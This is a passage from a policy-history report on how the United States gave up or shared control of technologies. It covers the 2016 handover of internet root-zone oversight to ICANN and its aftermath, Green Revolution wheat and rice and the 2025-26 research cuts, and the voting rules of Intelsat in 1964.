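The official explanation is that the government had always meant to give up oversight. In its 1998 policy statement, it said it wanted to finish the handover by 30 September 2000 at the latest. NTIA described the 2016 transfer as the last step in an 18-year effort to privatise the naming system.

This can't be the full explanation, because the government changed its mind before eventually returning to its original plan. In 2005 it announced that it would keep its role in authorising changes to the root zone, as Digital Watch's *U.S. Principles on the internet’s domain name and addressing system* records. A later letter, quoted in CircleID's *US in Control of Internet Root Zone*, said that Commerce had "no plans" to hand management of the root zone file to ICANN.

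Other governments had been objecting for years. The United Nations held a World Summit on the Information Society in two parts, in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Delegates in Geneva couldn't agree on who should govern the internet. CircleID's *WSIS+20*, an account of the summits and their later reviews, describes some governments' desire for an intergovernmental council for the internet. The Tunis meeting instead led to the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and other groups could discuss policy but had no authority over the root zone. The American announcement of 2005 came a few months before Tunis, so foreign pressure seems at first to have made the US government more determined to keep its oversight.

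The dispute moved to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency where governments make the decisions. At its 2012 conference in Dubai, 89 countries signed a revised telecommunications treaty. The United States and many of its allies refused, partly because they feared it would give governments more power over the internet. American diplomats were arguing that no government should run the internet while their own had a unique position in the naming system. The Congressional Research Service reports that supporters of the transfer saw this as a paradox that weakened the American case.

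In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed how extensively the agency spied on internet traffic. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Open Internet Was Always American. Now It's a Weapon*, this ended many countries' assumption that a US-centred internet was politically neutral. The spying had nothing to do with the root zone, a public list that gives nobody access to anyone's messages. But NTIA's role was the most visible sign of American privilege, and Washington could give it up without affecting its intelligence agencies. In October 2013, ICANN and the other main technical bodies called for faster "globalization" of ICANN and its functions. NTIA announced the transfer on 14 March 2014.

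NTIA's explanation for the transfer doesn't mention Snowden. The agency said that its role had long irritated foreign governments, and that demands for a government-run replacement would grow if the United States stayed. The timing suggests that Snowden's disclosures mattered, probably by making a known problem urgent, but they are unlikely to be the sole cause. The 1998 plan and the dispute with the ITU predated them, and NTIA had to decide what to do about the contract because it was due to run out in 2015. Critics of the transfer argued that the disclosures had strengthened the governments that wanted control, which made it a bad time to remove the American safeguard.

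### The conditions of 2014

NTIA asked ICANN to bring together the internet's "multistakeholder" community, meaning the companies, engineers, user groups and governments that take part in ICANN's decisions, to write a plan. The plan needed broad support and had to:

- support and enhance this multistakeholder model;
- maintain the security, stability and resilience of the naming system;
- meet the needs and expectations of the customers and partners who relied on the service;
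- maintain the openness of the internet.

NTIA also said it would reject any plan that replaced its role with a government-led or intergovernmental organisation. This was the most important term for other states, because it meant that none of them, alone or as a group, could take over the special position the United States was giving up.

The community took two years to produce its plan, which made ICANN the overseer of the naming work. The plan also created the Empowered Community, a new body through which ICANN's constituent groups could reject ICANN's budget, remove individual directors or dismiss the entire board. They could enforce these powers in court. The planners checked the design against 37 possible emergencies, including insolvency and capture by one group.

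Foreign governments gained very little formal authority when US oversight ended. Intelsat's founding agreement let the American share of votes fall as other countries joined the satellite organisation, but at ICANN states had no national votes to redistribute. They sit on a committee that advises the board, and government officials still can't be voting directors. Under the new rules, the board needs 60 percent of its votes to reject the committee's advice, up from a simple majority, which means ten of its 16 votes instead of nine. The higher threshold applies only if no government formally objects to the advice, so the United States can keep it from applying by objecting.

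### The opponents' case

Many members of Congress, mostly Republicans, wanted to stop or delay the transfer. Congress barred NTIA from spending money on it in fiscal years 2015 and 2016, which helped push the date back from 2015.

The strongest objection was that the US government would be giving up leverage it probably couldn't regain. Its oversight reassured people that somebody could intervene if ICANN failed. Some people who accepted the transfer in principle wanted to extend the contract until they had seen the new arrangements work. NTIA replied that ICANN's daily work wouldn't change and that a trial made little sense, since the new powers were for emergencies that might never happen. Supporters added that a delay would make the United States look insincere and help the governments that wanted the UN in charge. The opponents were right that the transfer was a one-way step. But their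 case depended on US oversight being worth more than the resentment it caused, and nobody could point to an occasion when Washington had needed it.

They also said that the transfer would endanger free speech. Stephen Miller, then an adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, warned that it would cede control to countries such as China and Russia and that "Internet freedom will be lost for good". But the root zone contains no web pages, and China censors the internet through networks on its own territory, which NTIA's contract did not prevent. A hostile majority at ICANN could have done some damage, for instance by refusing new top-level domains or adding conditions to its contracts with the companies that sell domain names. The plan defined ICANN's mission more narrowly to try to prevent this, and outside experts hired by NTIA thought the chance of a government takeover was "extremely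 remote".

Opponents argued that the root zone file belonged to the United States, and that under the Constitution only Congress can dispose of federal property. NTIA answered that it was only ending a contract for services it no longer needed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in September 2016 that the file was probably not federal property.

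The attorneys general of Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas challenged the end of US oversight in a federal court in Texas in the last days of the contract. Managing IP's *Domain name system transitions to private sector* reports that the judge rejected their challenge that Friday afternoon and the contract expired at midnight.

### Ukraine's request to remove Russia's domains

The best test of the new arrangement came in 2022. On 28 February, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to ask ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains, including .ru, and to help shut down the root servers in Russia. He argued that this would limit Russian propaganda and cyberattacks.

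ICANN refused two days later. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that ICANN had no mandate to punish countries or restrict their access, whatever the provocation. He said its rules didn't let it disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative, and that independent organisations run the root servers. If ICANN had agreed, Russian banks, hospitals and opposition websites under .ru would have become unreachable along with the government's.

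The refusal is good evidence that ICANN would stay neutral under moral pressure, since few requests could have found more sympathy in the United States and Europe. It's weaker evidence that ICANN would resist American pressure, because Washington didn't order it to remove the domains and Marby never had to choose between ICANN's principles and American law. ICANN might also have refused under the old arrangement, since NTIA had never used its authority to cut anyone off.

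### What the United States still holds

The plan deliberately kept ICANN's legal seat in California, so American courts can still give it orders. Lawfare's *Seizing Iran's Domain Name* describes an attempt to use this power before US oversight ended. American victims of attacks sponsored by Iran had won a judgment against its government, and they asked a US court to make ICANN hand over .ir, Iran's top-level domain. ICANN resisted, with the US government's support, and in August 2016 an appeals court ruled in its favour. The judges reasoned that forcing a transfer of .ir would harm too many other people who relied on the system, but they did not rule that American courts lack authority over a foreign country's domain.

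ICANN must comply with American sanctions, so it needs a licence from the US Treasury to provide some services to people in heavily sanctioned countries. It has told applicants for new domains that it obtained such licences in the past, but that the Treasury could refuse one. A foreign organisation may therefore still depend on an American official's decision, even though NTIA no longer checks changes to the root zone.

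The Commerce Department also still has a contract with Verisign. Since 2016 the contract has mainly concerned .com, and Verisign maintains the root zone under a separate agreement with ICANN. But Verisign is an American company whose main business is .com, so it would find it hard to defy the government.

American authorities routinely use their power over .com addresses. In July 2026 the US Department of Justice announced action against sites illegally streaming World Cup matches (*United States Seizes More Than 1,000 Internet Domains*, 2026). The same month, according to BTW Media, the Texas attorney general's office said that a court had ordered Verisign to lock the domain of a pornography site whose owner had ignored a lawsuit. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas court orders porn site to pay $9M bond to unlock domain name* reports that the lock will stay until the owner posts a bond of $9.14 million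 and starts checking visitors' ages. Some network operators were alarmed, but Beecher (2026) reminded them in *New DNS vulnerability* that federal authorities had been seizing .com names for over a decade. A business in Nairobi can avoid this particular risk by using a .ke address, because Verisign doesn't run .ke.

American power is harder to avoid when American companies run a service on their own computers. In 2026 the Trump administration ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most capable models, even at institutions in allied countries. It later reversed the order, as Lawfare notes. Such an order takes effect as soon as one company obeys, while cutting a country out of the root zone would require operators around the world to cooperate.

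Within ICANN the United States now has to persuade others. Domain Incite, a news site about the domain name industry, thought the second Trump administration would need the agreement of the full governmental committee to block an expansion of top-level domains. On its own, the United States could issue warnings about individual applications, but applicants are free to ignore them. Before October 2016, NTIA could have refused to authorise the new domains.

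### Disputes over the root servers and the UN's role

NASA, the Defense Department and the US Army also run three of the 13 root servers, one each. *Root Server System Governance Working Group (GWG) Deliverables* (Verd, 2026), sent to ICANN in February 2026, proposes a council that could appoint and remove root server operators. In CircleID's *ICANN's Ultimate Demise?*, Michael Palage, a lawyer with long experience of ICANN, warned that the Trump administration wouldn't accept a Californian non-profit with the power to remove the US military from "critical national infrastructure". He thought the president might respond with an order to reclaim the functions that Commerce gave up in 2016.

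Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, replied in the comments that the root servers are global infrastructure and that those run by the US military are among the worst performers. He added that if Americans call root servers national assets, China, India and Russia will have a better argument for demanding their own. The Internet Architecture Board, a committee of senior engineers, raised a different objection to the plan in October 2026, telling ICANN that the council would be too lenient with the operators, who would hold 12 of its 24 votes. ICANN's board was still considering the plan later that month, according to Domain Brief's *Das IAB stellt sich gegen das geplante Aufsichtsmodell für die Root-Server*.

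The UN's 20-year review of the summits, known as WSIS+20, tested whether the American concession had reduced support for intergovernmental control. In December 2025, the *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) reaffirmed that governing the internet must involve companies, engineers and civil society as well as governments. It also made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. Russia and some developing countries had wanted a separate track in the forum where governments would negotiate recommendations. Instead, they got a promise of "dialogue among Governments" in which the other groups would also take part.

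The greatest threat to the agreement came from the United States. According to CircleID, Washington objected to the text's references to gender, climate and the UN's development goals, and at one point said it couldn't support the text. A group of American technology organisations wrote to the State Department to defend the forum and the multistakeholder approach. On the final day, the US delegation spoke last, listed its reservations and let the text pass without a vote.

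The outcome is roughly what NTIA had hoped for in 2014, although no one can know how the negotiations would have gone if the United States had kept its contract. The governments that want a larger role are still pursuing one. Before the ITU's November 2026 conference in Doha, the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) said a central question was whether governments would use the conference to expand the agency's authority over the internet. Some proposals concerned the security of the naming system and the management of internet identifiers. The conference ended on 27 November, and CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that the ITU didn't explain in its closing announcement what had happened to them.

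## Green Revolution crops: giving others the capacity to produce

Like the internet's protocols, the high-yielding wheat and rice of the Green Revolution gave people in other countries the capacity to produce. Once farmers in India or the Philippines had the seed, they could grow more of it, and local breeders could improve it. The crops are a weak example of a state opening a closed technology, because breeders developed them for poor countries from the start and no government had kept them for its own use. They are more useful for showing what people abroad can do with a technology once they have it, and what they still need from others.

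### Why shorter plants yield more

Traditional wheat grows taller and carries heavier heads of grain when it gets a lot of nitrogen fertiliser. With too much, the stems can't hold the heads up, and wind or rain knocks the plants flat, which agronomists call lodging. Grain on the ground rots and is hard to harvest, so a farmer who adds more fertiliser may end up with less to sell.

Height matters because the stem acts as a lever. If a head of weight W sits at height h on a stem that leans at an angle θ, the turning force at the base is W × h × sin θ. A stem that is a third shorter can therefore carry a head 50 percent heavier with the same turning force at its base. Short plants also put less of their growth into straw and more into grain, which makes up roughly 30 percent of the above-ground weight of a traditional tall rice plant and about 50 percent of a short one.

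Breeders produced the short plants by ordinary crossing, without genetic engineering. The dwarfing genes in wheat make the plant respond weakly to gibberellin, a hormone that lengthens stems. The dwarfing gene in rice makes the plant produce less of the hormone.

### From Japan and Taiwan to Mexico and the Philippines

The wheat genes came from Norin 10, a variety that Japanese breeders released in 1935 and that was partly descended from American wheats. In 1946 Samuel Salmon, an American agronomist working for the occupation authorities in Japan, sent seed home. Orville Vogel, a government breeder in Washington State, crossed Norin 10 with local wheat. In the early 1950s he sent some of the offspring to Norman Borlaug, an American who was breeding wheat in Mexico for the Rockefeller Foundation.

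Borlaug's first task in Mexico was to defeat stem rust, a fungus that was ruining harvests. He bred two generations a year, one in the north-west near sea level and one in the highlands near Mexico City. This halved the time he needed, and plants that did well in both places tended to do well in other countries too. *Borlaug Wheat and the Green Revolution* (Stubblefield, 2026) reports that Mexico grew enough wheat to feed itself by 1956. The short varieties didn't contribute to this, because Borlaug didn't release the first of them until 1962.

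Short rice came from Dee-geo-woo-gen, a variety found in a single farmer's field, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Breeders in Taiwan used it to develop Taichung Native 1. In 1962, breeders at the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines crossed Dee-geo-woo-gen with a tall Indonesian variety, and in 1966 they released IR8, soon nicknamed "miracle rice". Few poor countries could match the scale of IRRI's work. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) reports that India's entire rice programme made a few dozen crosses a year around 1960, while IRRI averaged more than 2,500 a year in its early years.

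### Seed that nobody can recall

Wheat and rice mostly pollinate themselves, so the seed a farmer saves grows into nearly the same variety. If she sows 100 kg on one hectare, harvests 3 tonnes and sells it all as seed, it will plant 30 hectares the next season and 900 the season after that. In 1966 India ordered 18,000 tons of Mexican wheat seed for a little over $2.5 million, or about $140 a ton. It was the largest seed purchase in history at the time, and India could then multiply the seed itself.

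The research centres put their varieties in the public domain, and many spread as farmers sold or gave seed to each other. Gollin and colleagues conclude that property rights and weak governments did little to slow their spread. Once farmers were sharing the seed, neither the Rockefeller Foundation nor the US government could have recalled it.

Hybrid maize, by contrast, loses much of its vigour when farmers replant it, so they have to buy new seed each year from whoever maintains the parent lines. India imported more than 50 maize hybrids after the Second World War but, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, had no seed industry able to keep those lines pure. A country that received hybrid maize without the parent lines could grow the crop but couldn't produce the seed, so it depended on a supplier that could stop selling.

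Indian breeders used wheat and rice from abroad to develop their own varieties. They bred Kalyan Sona from one of Borlaug's crosses, and it became one of the country's main wheats. In 1964 an Indian official brought two kilograms of the rice variety Taichung Native 1 home from IRRI in his suitcase, and Indian breeders later used it to produce Jaya.

Growing the new varieties well required skilled people in the receiving countries. When Borlaug visited India in 1965, he found thin stands of Mexican wheat on plots where scientists had left out the recommended fertiliser and weed control, but two plant scientists who had trained with him in Mexico were growing the same varieties successfully. Stubblefield notes that Bangladesh, which had no research base comparable to India's, took up the new varieties almost a decade later.

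### Who paid, and why

The Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government started the wheat programme together in 1943. Stubblefield describes its original purpose as wholly domestic, while the Rockefeller Archive Center says it always aimed at methods that would work elsewhere. The two partners may have wanted different things. The Ford and Rockefeller Foundations set up IRRI in 1960, and later that decade the Mexican programme became the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT, its Spanish acronym). A chapter in *Agricultural Science as International Development* (2024) calls CIMMYT "born a Mexican institution with an intended international focus".

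The US Agency for International Development (USAID) became a major funder as the new seeds were proving successful. In 1971 governments and foundations created CGIAR, originally the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, to support the four existing centres. The network later grew to 15 centres.

The donors kept much of the control. *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2020) reports that the centres could decide how to spend about 80 percent of their money in 1971, but only half by 2000 and very little after 2010, as donors tied their grants to particular projects. In 2017, low- and middle-income countries, whose farmers the research is for, provided 8.5 percent of the funding. The United States has always had a seat on the governing body and has influenced which countries CGIAR works with, according to *A Good Global Investment for the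 United States* (Hill, McNamara and colleagues, 2025). Governments that disliked CGIAR's priorities still had more independence than GPS users ever did, because they could breed their own varieties from the seed they had.

American officials had a saying, "Where hunger goes, Communism follows." In his book *The Hungry World*, the historian Nick Cullather argues that Washington promoted the new farming to prevent revolution in the Asian countryside. The Nation's *Where Hunger Goes*, a review of the book, calls his case on this point airtight, though it faults him for treating the politics of hunger as newer than it was. The name "Green Revolution" comes from a March 1968 speech by William Gaud, the head of USAID, who contrasted it with the "violent Red Revolution" of the Soviets. Gaud was trying to win back a Congress that had lost much of its enthusiasm for foreign aid because of the Vietnam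 War, so his speech is better evidence of what he thought would persuade Congress than of why anyone had bred the wheat.

The programme began in 1943, when the Soviet Union was an American ally, so fear of communism can't explain its origin. But American strategy already played a part. Shortly before he became vice president in 1941, Henry Wallace urged the Rockefeller Foundation to work in Mexico, partly because he expected this to help American economic and military aims. By 1951 the foundation's own papers included both humanitarian and strategic reasons. Chester Barnard, its president, wrote that the balance between population and resources was a basic problem of all unindustrialised countries, and added that India was "of central strategic importance".

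These motives probably reinforced each other. The breeders and many of their sponsors wanted to prevent famine, and the Cold War helped to secure government money and directed much of it to Asia. The very low risk to the United States also helped. Short wheat had no use as a weapon, and in the 1960s the country had surplus grain it was already selling cheaply or giving away. Washington was less generous when farmers abroad threatened American sales, and in 1986 Congress restricted aid for foreign crops that would compete with American exports.

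### What the crops did for poor countries

On experimental plots, Mexican wheat yielded more than 55 bushels an acre in its first year in India, where yields had stayed at 11 or 12. Ordinary farmers got smaller gains than scientists, who had good land and plenty of fertiliser. Average Indian wheat yields grew by 2.6 percent a year from 1968 to 1985, or about 55 percent over the period.

The varieties' effect on whole economies is harder to isolate, because the countries that adopted them were also changing in many other ways. Gollin and colleagues estimated it in two steps, using data from 90 developing countries.

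Gollin and colleagues worked out when high-yielding varieties of each crop became available. Wheat and rice farmers got them in the 1960s, while cassava and sorghum farmers got them later. The crops that did not yet have new varieties give an idea of how yields would have changed without them. The researchers compared the two groups before and after each release and found that the new varieties added as much as 1.3 percentage points a year to yield growth for some crops.

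Then they combined these results with each country's crop mix before the Green Revolution. Suppose new seed raises wheat yields by 50 percent and cassava yields by 10 percent. For a country growing 60 percent wheat and 40 percent cassava, the expected gain would be 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34 percent. For a country growing 10 percent wheat and 90 percent cassava, it would be 14 percent. Neither figure depends on how well the country's government later ran its farms or its economy. If countries with larger expected gains then grew richer faster, the seed is a plausible cause.

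By this method, the varieties raised food-crop yields by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010. If the Green Revolution had started ten years later, GDP per person in the developing countries studied would have been 17 percent, or $1,273, lower in 2010. In the least developed countries, it would have been $392 lower. The world would also have had over 200 million more people, because higher incomes led families to have fewer children.

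The 17 percent figure depends on the assumption, which is open to some doubt, that a country's original mix of crops had no other connection with its later growth. Several rice-growing countries in Asia also got richer by exporting manufactured goods, so some of the growth attributed to seed may have come from factories. Gollin and colleagues report that their results survive a range of checks. They are much less sure of their estimate that, with no Green Revolution at all, average incomes might be half what they are.

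### What American farmers gained

American farmers grow descendants of the same plants. Hill and colleagues report that about 60 percent of US wheat land is planted with varieties that have CIMMYT ancestry, and that these varieties have raised national wheat yields by about 2 percent. American breeders also rely on CGIAR's collections of germplasm, the seed and other living plant material used to develop new varieties. These collections now supply 85 percent of the foreign crop material the United States acquires, up from 18 percent in the 1990s.

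USAID's *How the United States Benefits from Agricultural and Food Security Investments* puts the benefit to US farmers from new wheat and rice at $3.4 to $15.6 billion between 1960 and 1993. The estimate goes back to Pardey, Alston and colleagues (1996), in *Hidden harvest*, who compared the cost of American aid to CIMMYT and IRRI with what the United States got back. Weltagrarbericht's *Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology* gives the breakdown by crop:

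| Varieties | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIMMYT wheat | $3.4 billion | $14.6 billion |
| IRRI rice | $0.03 billion | $1 billion |
| Both | $3.43 billion | $15.6 billion |

The range is therefore right for the two crops together, but the label is slightly inaccurate. Weltagrarbericht dates the wheat gains from 1970, which is more plausible because CIMMYT didn't exist in 1960. It also describes them as gains to the American economy as a whole.

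The range is so wide because breeders cross plants from many places. If one of an American wheat variety's four grandparents came from CIMMYT, an economist might credit CIMMYT with a quarter of the improvement or with all of it.

More seriously, the wheat estimate left out the effect of foreign harvests on the world price. For example, an American farmer who sold 100 tons at $150 a ton would earn $15,000. Better seed would raise her harvest to 102 tons, but if farmers abroad had the same seed and their extra grain lowered the price by 5 percent, she would earn only $14,535. Shoppers gain from the lower price, so the country may still gain overall, but "benefits to US farmers" is probably too generous a description.

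The newer estimates also need some caution. Hill and colleagues credit CGIAR wheat with at least $15 billion in extra profits for US farmers since 1971. They work for the International Food Policy Research Institute, a CGIAR centre that also published *Hidden Harvest*, and they wrote in March 2025, when American funding was at risk. Their paper gives the resulting increase in US exports as $35 billion a year in one place and $35 million in another. The United States very likely got back more than it spent, since it shared the cost with many other donors, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much more.

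### Fertiliser, water and American grain

The new varieties needed fertiliser and a steady supply of water to reach their full yields, and having the seed didn't give farmers either. India had to import much of its fertiliser. Gaud boasted in his 1968 speech that the United States was attaching conditions to food aid and loans, including requirements that governments let prices guide farmers and move fertiliser production and distribution into private hands.

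Food aid gave Washington more leverage than the seed did. India had relied on cheap American grain since the 1950s under a programme later named Food for Peace. When the main agreement ran out in the summer of 1965, President Lyndon Johnson refused to sign another long one. He released grain for a month or two at a time and often decided personally when the next shipment could go. The monsoon failed in both 1965 and 1966. Officials talked of living "from ship to mouth" while India imported about 10 million tonnes of grain a year, most of it American.

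Johnson wanted India to spend more on farming and other rich countries to share the cost of feeding it. He also resented Indian criticism of the bombing of North Vietnam. In November 1965 the American and Indian agriculture ministers met in Rome, where India promised to invest more in fertiliser and new seed, and Johnson released more grain soon afterwards. The pressure did not stop India from criticising the war, and its effect on farm policy is debatable because India's minister, Chidambaram Subramaniam, already favoured most of these changes.

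The pressure also made Indian leaders more determined to do without American grain, much as arguments with Washington strengthened European support for Galileo. The new wheat helped make that possible. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1964–65, before the drought, to nearly 24 million in 1970–71. The United States used food as leverage over India while helping it escape that leverage. Johnson seems to have accepted this, since he was pressing India to grow more of its own food.

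### Lost varieties and unequal gains

Critics say the new crops drove out the old ones. Stubblefield reports that scientists had recorded about 110,000 varieties of rice in India before the Green Revolution, and that a 2006 survey found that 90 percent of them were extinct. Large areas of similar plants are easier for a pest or disease to destroy, so farmers bought more pesticide. Heavy irrigation lowered the water table, and too much chemical fertiliser damaged the soil.

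Varieties that farmers no longer grow can still survive in seed banks. CIMMYT's holds more than 150,000 types of wheat and maize, some of which no longer exist anywhere else, and IRRI keeps a similar collection of rice. But stored seed doesn't keep adapting to local conditions as a crop in the field does, and farmers' knowledge of how to grow it may die out. IR8 was vulnerable to several insects and diseases, so in the 1970s IRRI's breeders developed IR36, which could resist many of them. Gollin and colleagues find that higher yields reduced the amount of land under crops, a gain to weigh against the damage to soil and water.

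Stubblefield argues that most Indian farmers couldn't afford the fertiliser and water, so scientists concentrated on wealthy landowners. Poorer farmers got fewer of the benefits and had to live with the environmental damage. The economist Amartya Sen argued in his work on famine that people often starve because they can't buy food, even when there is enough of it. A larger harvest therefore doesn't automatically feed everyone.

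Defenders answer that a larger harvest makes food cheaper, and poor people spend much of their income on food. Alston and colleagues draw on hundreds of studies to estimate that CGIAR research has returned about $10 for every $1 spent. They also say that "the lion's share" went to the poor, but they infer this from who grows and eats staple crops, and they acknowledge that their review didn't focus on how the gains were distributed. Poor families who bought their food probably did benefit. Small farmers who couldn't afford the new methods and had to sell their grain at the lower price fared worse.

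Some regions gained little for decades. The early wheat and rice varieties suited irrigated land in Asia and Latin America, and attempts to repeat the Asian approach in sub-Saharan Africa failed at first. Anyone was free to use the seed, but much of it didn't match the crops and growing conditions there.

### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID, which had been spending about $150 million a year on agricultural science. Pulitzer Center's *For the World's Food Supply, Federal Funding Cuts Have Long-Term Impacts* (2026) reports that 16 of the 17 university laboratories in USAID's research programme were ordered to stop work. The director of an Illinois laboratory that was developing soybean varieties for West Africa had to close it and lay off 30 people.

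CIMMYT lost about $80 million, or 40 percent of its budget, when the United States and other donors cut funding, according to the Pulitzer Center's *America's Retreat From Agricultural Science* (2026). CIMMYT's director put the American share at $60 million, well above the $34.7 million that USAID gave in 2023, according to The Week's *As US funding dries up*. The difference may include grants that CIMMYT expected but hadn't yet received.

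Farmers went on planting the seed they already had, which no budget decision in Washington could take away. Hill and colleagues report that by 2020 CGIAR crops covered more than 544 million acres (about 220 million hectares) in Asia, Africa and Latin America. But a variety becomes less valuable as pests and diseases evolve. In the late 1990s scientists in Uganda identified Ug99, a strain of stem rust that could overcome a resistance gene breeders had relied on for decades, and countries turned to CIMMYT for resistant wheat. In September 2025 CIMMYT's director warned that the centre's disease surveillance could collapse by the end of the year. India can breed its own replacements, but poorer countries depend more on the international centres.

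The United States restored some of its funding, partly because of China. Chinese officials and scientists had been visiting CIMMYT more often, and Mexican officials said they worried that China might want to move the centre closer to China in return for its support. In November 2025 the State Department told Congress that this would give China "unprecedented access" to valuable data, and promised CIMMYT $32 million from a fund for countering Chinese influence. CIMMYT already has to share most of its seed collection with breeders around the world under a 2006 agreement linked to a UN treaty, so China would gain more from influence over CIMMYT's future work than from access to its existing seed.

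On 18 February 2026, CIMMYT (2026) announced a $40 million award from the US government. It isn't clear whether this includes the earlier $32 million. The money will support new drought-tolerant varieties, the seed bank and disease warnings, according to Seed Today's *A renewed $40 million commitment from the U.S. Government*. Even if CIMMYT spends it all in one year, the award will replace only half of what the centre lost. The US ambassador to Mexico explained the award by saying "Food security is strategic security", according to Mexico News Daily's *US invests $40 million in Mexican agricultural research center*.

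The State Department also offered universities $64 million for up to seven new laboratories, according to Agri-Pulse's *Universities grapple with new look Feed the Future grants*. The department's *Call for Statements of Interest* still mentions benefits to the world's poorest regions, but says that "America First" investments should directly make America safer, stronger and more prosperous. Rebuilding will take time, since most of the old laboratories had closed by July 2026 and the cuts had broken partners' trust, according to Jerry Glover, who had managed much of USAID's research budget and was interviewed for Food Tank's *After USAID Who Will Fill the Gap in Agricultural Research*. New varieties take many years to reach farmers, and Philip Pardey, an economist who worked on *Hidden Harvest*, expects the cuts to affect harvests in the 2030s and 2040s.

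## Intelsat and Atoms for Peace: opening by membership and condition

Anyone could plant the new wheat, but satellite links and nuclear reactors came with conditions. A country that wanted satellite telephone links in the 1960s had to join Intelsat and help pay for it. Intelsat gave its members votes, so the United States shared control with other governments while it was still far ahead of them in satellite technology. A country that wanted an American nuclear reactor had to promise not to use it for weapons.

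### Why the United States shared its satellites

A communications satellite relays radio signals between ground stations too far apart to reach each other directly. In 1961 the Soviet Union had more powerful rockets, but the United States was ahead in the electronics these satellites needed. Two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the country could win the space race. Later that month Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote that communications satellites offered the "greatest promise in capturing the initiative in space from the USSR", as one of Kennedy's space advisers recalled for the COMSAT History Project. In the speech where he proposed landing on the Moon, Kennedy also asked Congress for $50 million to develop the satellites.

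In his *Letter to the Vice President* (1961), Kennedy asked for a global satellite system, with particular attention to newly developing nations. Kenny Grosselin notes in a history of early American satellite policy that European powers usually controlled what long-distance lines these countries had. According to MacAskill and Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Washington hoped that being first to build such a system would keep developing countries from turning communist, spread American culture, and draw these countries' economies away from their former colonial rulers.

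The telephone company AT&T, which had a near-monopoly on American long-distance calls, was unlikely to do this. Most of its overseas traffic was with Europe, and it had little commercial reason to serve anyone else. In 1960 it told regulators that it planned its own global system of medium-altitude satellites. These move across the sky, so each ground station needs costly antennas to follow them. A satellite about 36,000 km above the equator circles the Earth once a day and so stays over the same spot, which allows simpler stations that a poor country could afford.

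Congress responded in 1962 by creating Comsat, a private company under government supervision, to build a global system with other countries. The government was partly steering a private technology. The historian David Whalen finds in *The Origins of Satellite Communications, 1945-1965* that AT&T and Hughes Aircraft developed most of the technology themselves, though only the government had rockets to launch the satellites.

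Comsat could have built the satellites without foreign help. It raised $200 million from investors and had ordered its first satellite before any international agreement existed. But a telephone link needs a station at both ends, so other countries had to build stations or let Americans build them. They also had to agree, at an international body where each country had one vote, to reserve radio frequencies for satellites. A system that the United States imposed on other countries would also have had little value as propaganda.

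Forethought says that other countries put no substantial pressure on Washington to share. This seems right about the original decision to build a global system with foreign partners, but not about making those partners co-owners. Pelton (2025), in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry*, a history by a former Comsat employee, recalls that the US government first expected Comsat to sign a separate agreement with each country, but European governments bargained as a group and insisted on an international organisation. Papers in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues* support his account. American officials wrote in February 1964 that renting channels to Europeans would keep the most control in American hands, and a month later the Europeans refused to negotiate one by one.

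The Pentagon nearly spoiled the plan by proposing to use half of the system's capacity. Sweden and Austria reportedly said they couldn't take part, and President Lyndon Johnson's own advisers told him the arrangement would make American talk of peaceful cooperation look hypocritical. The armed forces ended up with their own satellites, which made Intelsat easier to share because foreign members were voting on a telephone network rather than on American military communications.

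### The votes in 1964

The founders signed interim terms in August 1964. Each member's votes equalled its share of the costs, which they estimated at $200 million, and the shares followed expected international telephone traffic. Long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, also counted, which raised the American figure. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the shares:

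| Member | Percent of votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| Britain | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Other European founders | 9.9 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Japan | 2.0 |

Forethought gives the American share as 60.1 percent instead of 61.0, apparently by swapping two digits. The difference affects whether the United States could have lost its majority. Countries that joined later could have at most 17 percent between them, so the founders would always keep at least 83 percent. The American share could therefore fall to 0.83 × 61.0 = 50.6 percent, still a majority (Forethought says 50.5). Starting from 60.1 percent, it could have fallen to 49.9 percent.

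The United States began with 61 percent of the votes, enough to settle routine business alone. For 14 kinds of important decision, including the choice of satellite, budgets and large contracts, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own votes by at least 12.5 percentage points, which at the start meant a total of 73.5 percent. Nothing could pass without the United States, because the other members together had only 39 percent. But the United States also needed support from other members on these important decisions, and Britain and France, with 14.5 percent between them, would have been enough.

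To stop an American proposal, opponents had to withhold more than 26.5 of those 39 points. Britain, France and West Germany had only 20.6, so they needed most of the smaller European members too. Even a united Europe could block decisions on the first satellites only briefly. If members still disagreed after 60 days about the type of satellite, a budget, a contract or a launch, the United States needed only 8.5 points from other members instead of 12.5. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 between them, and the United States had insisted on including them in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

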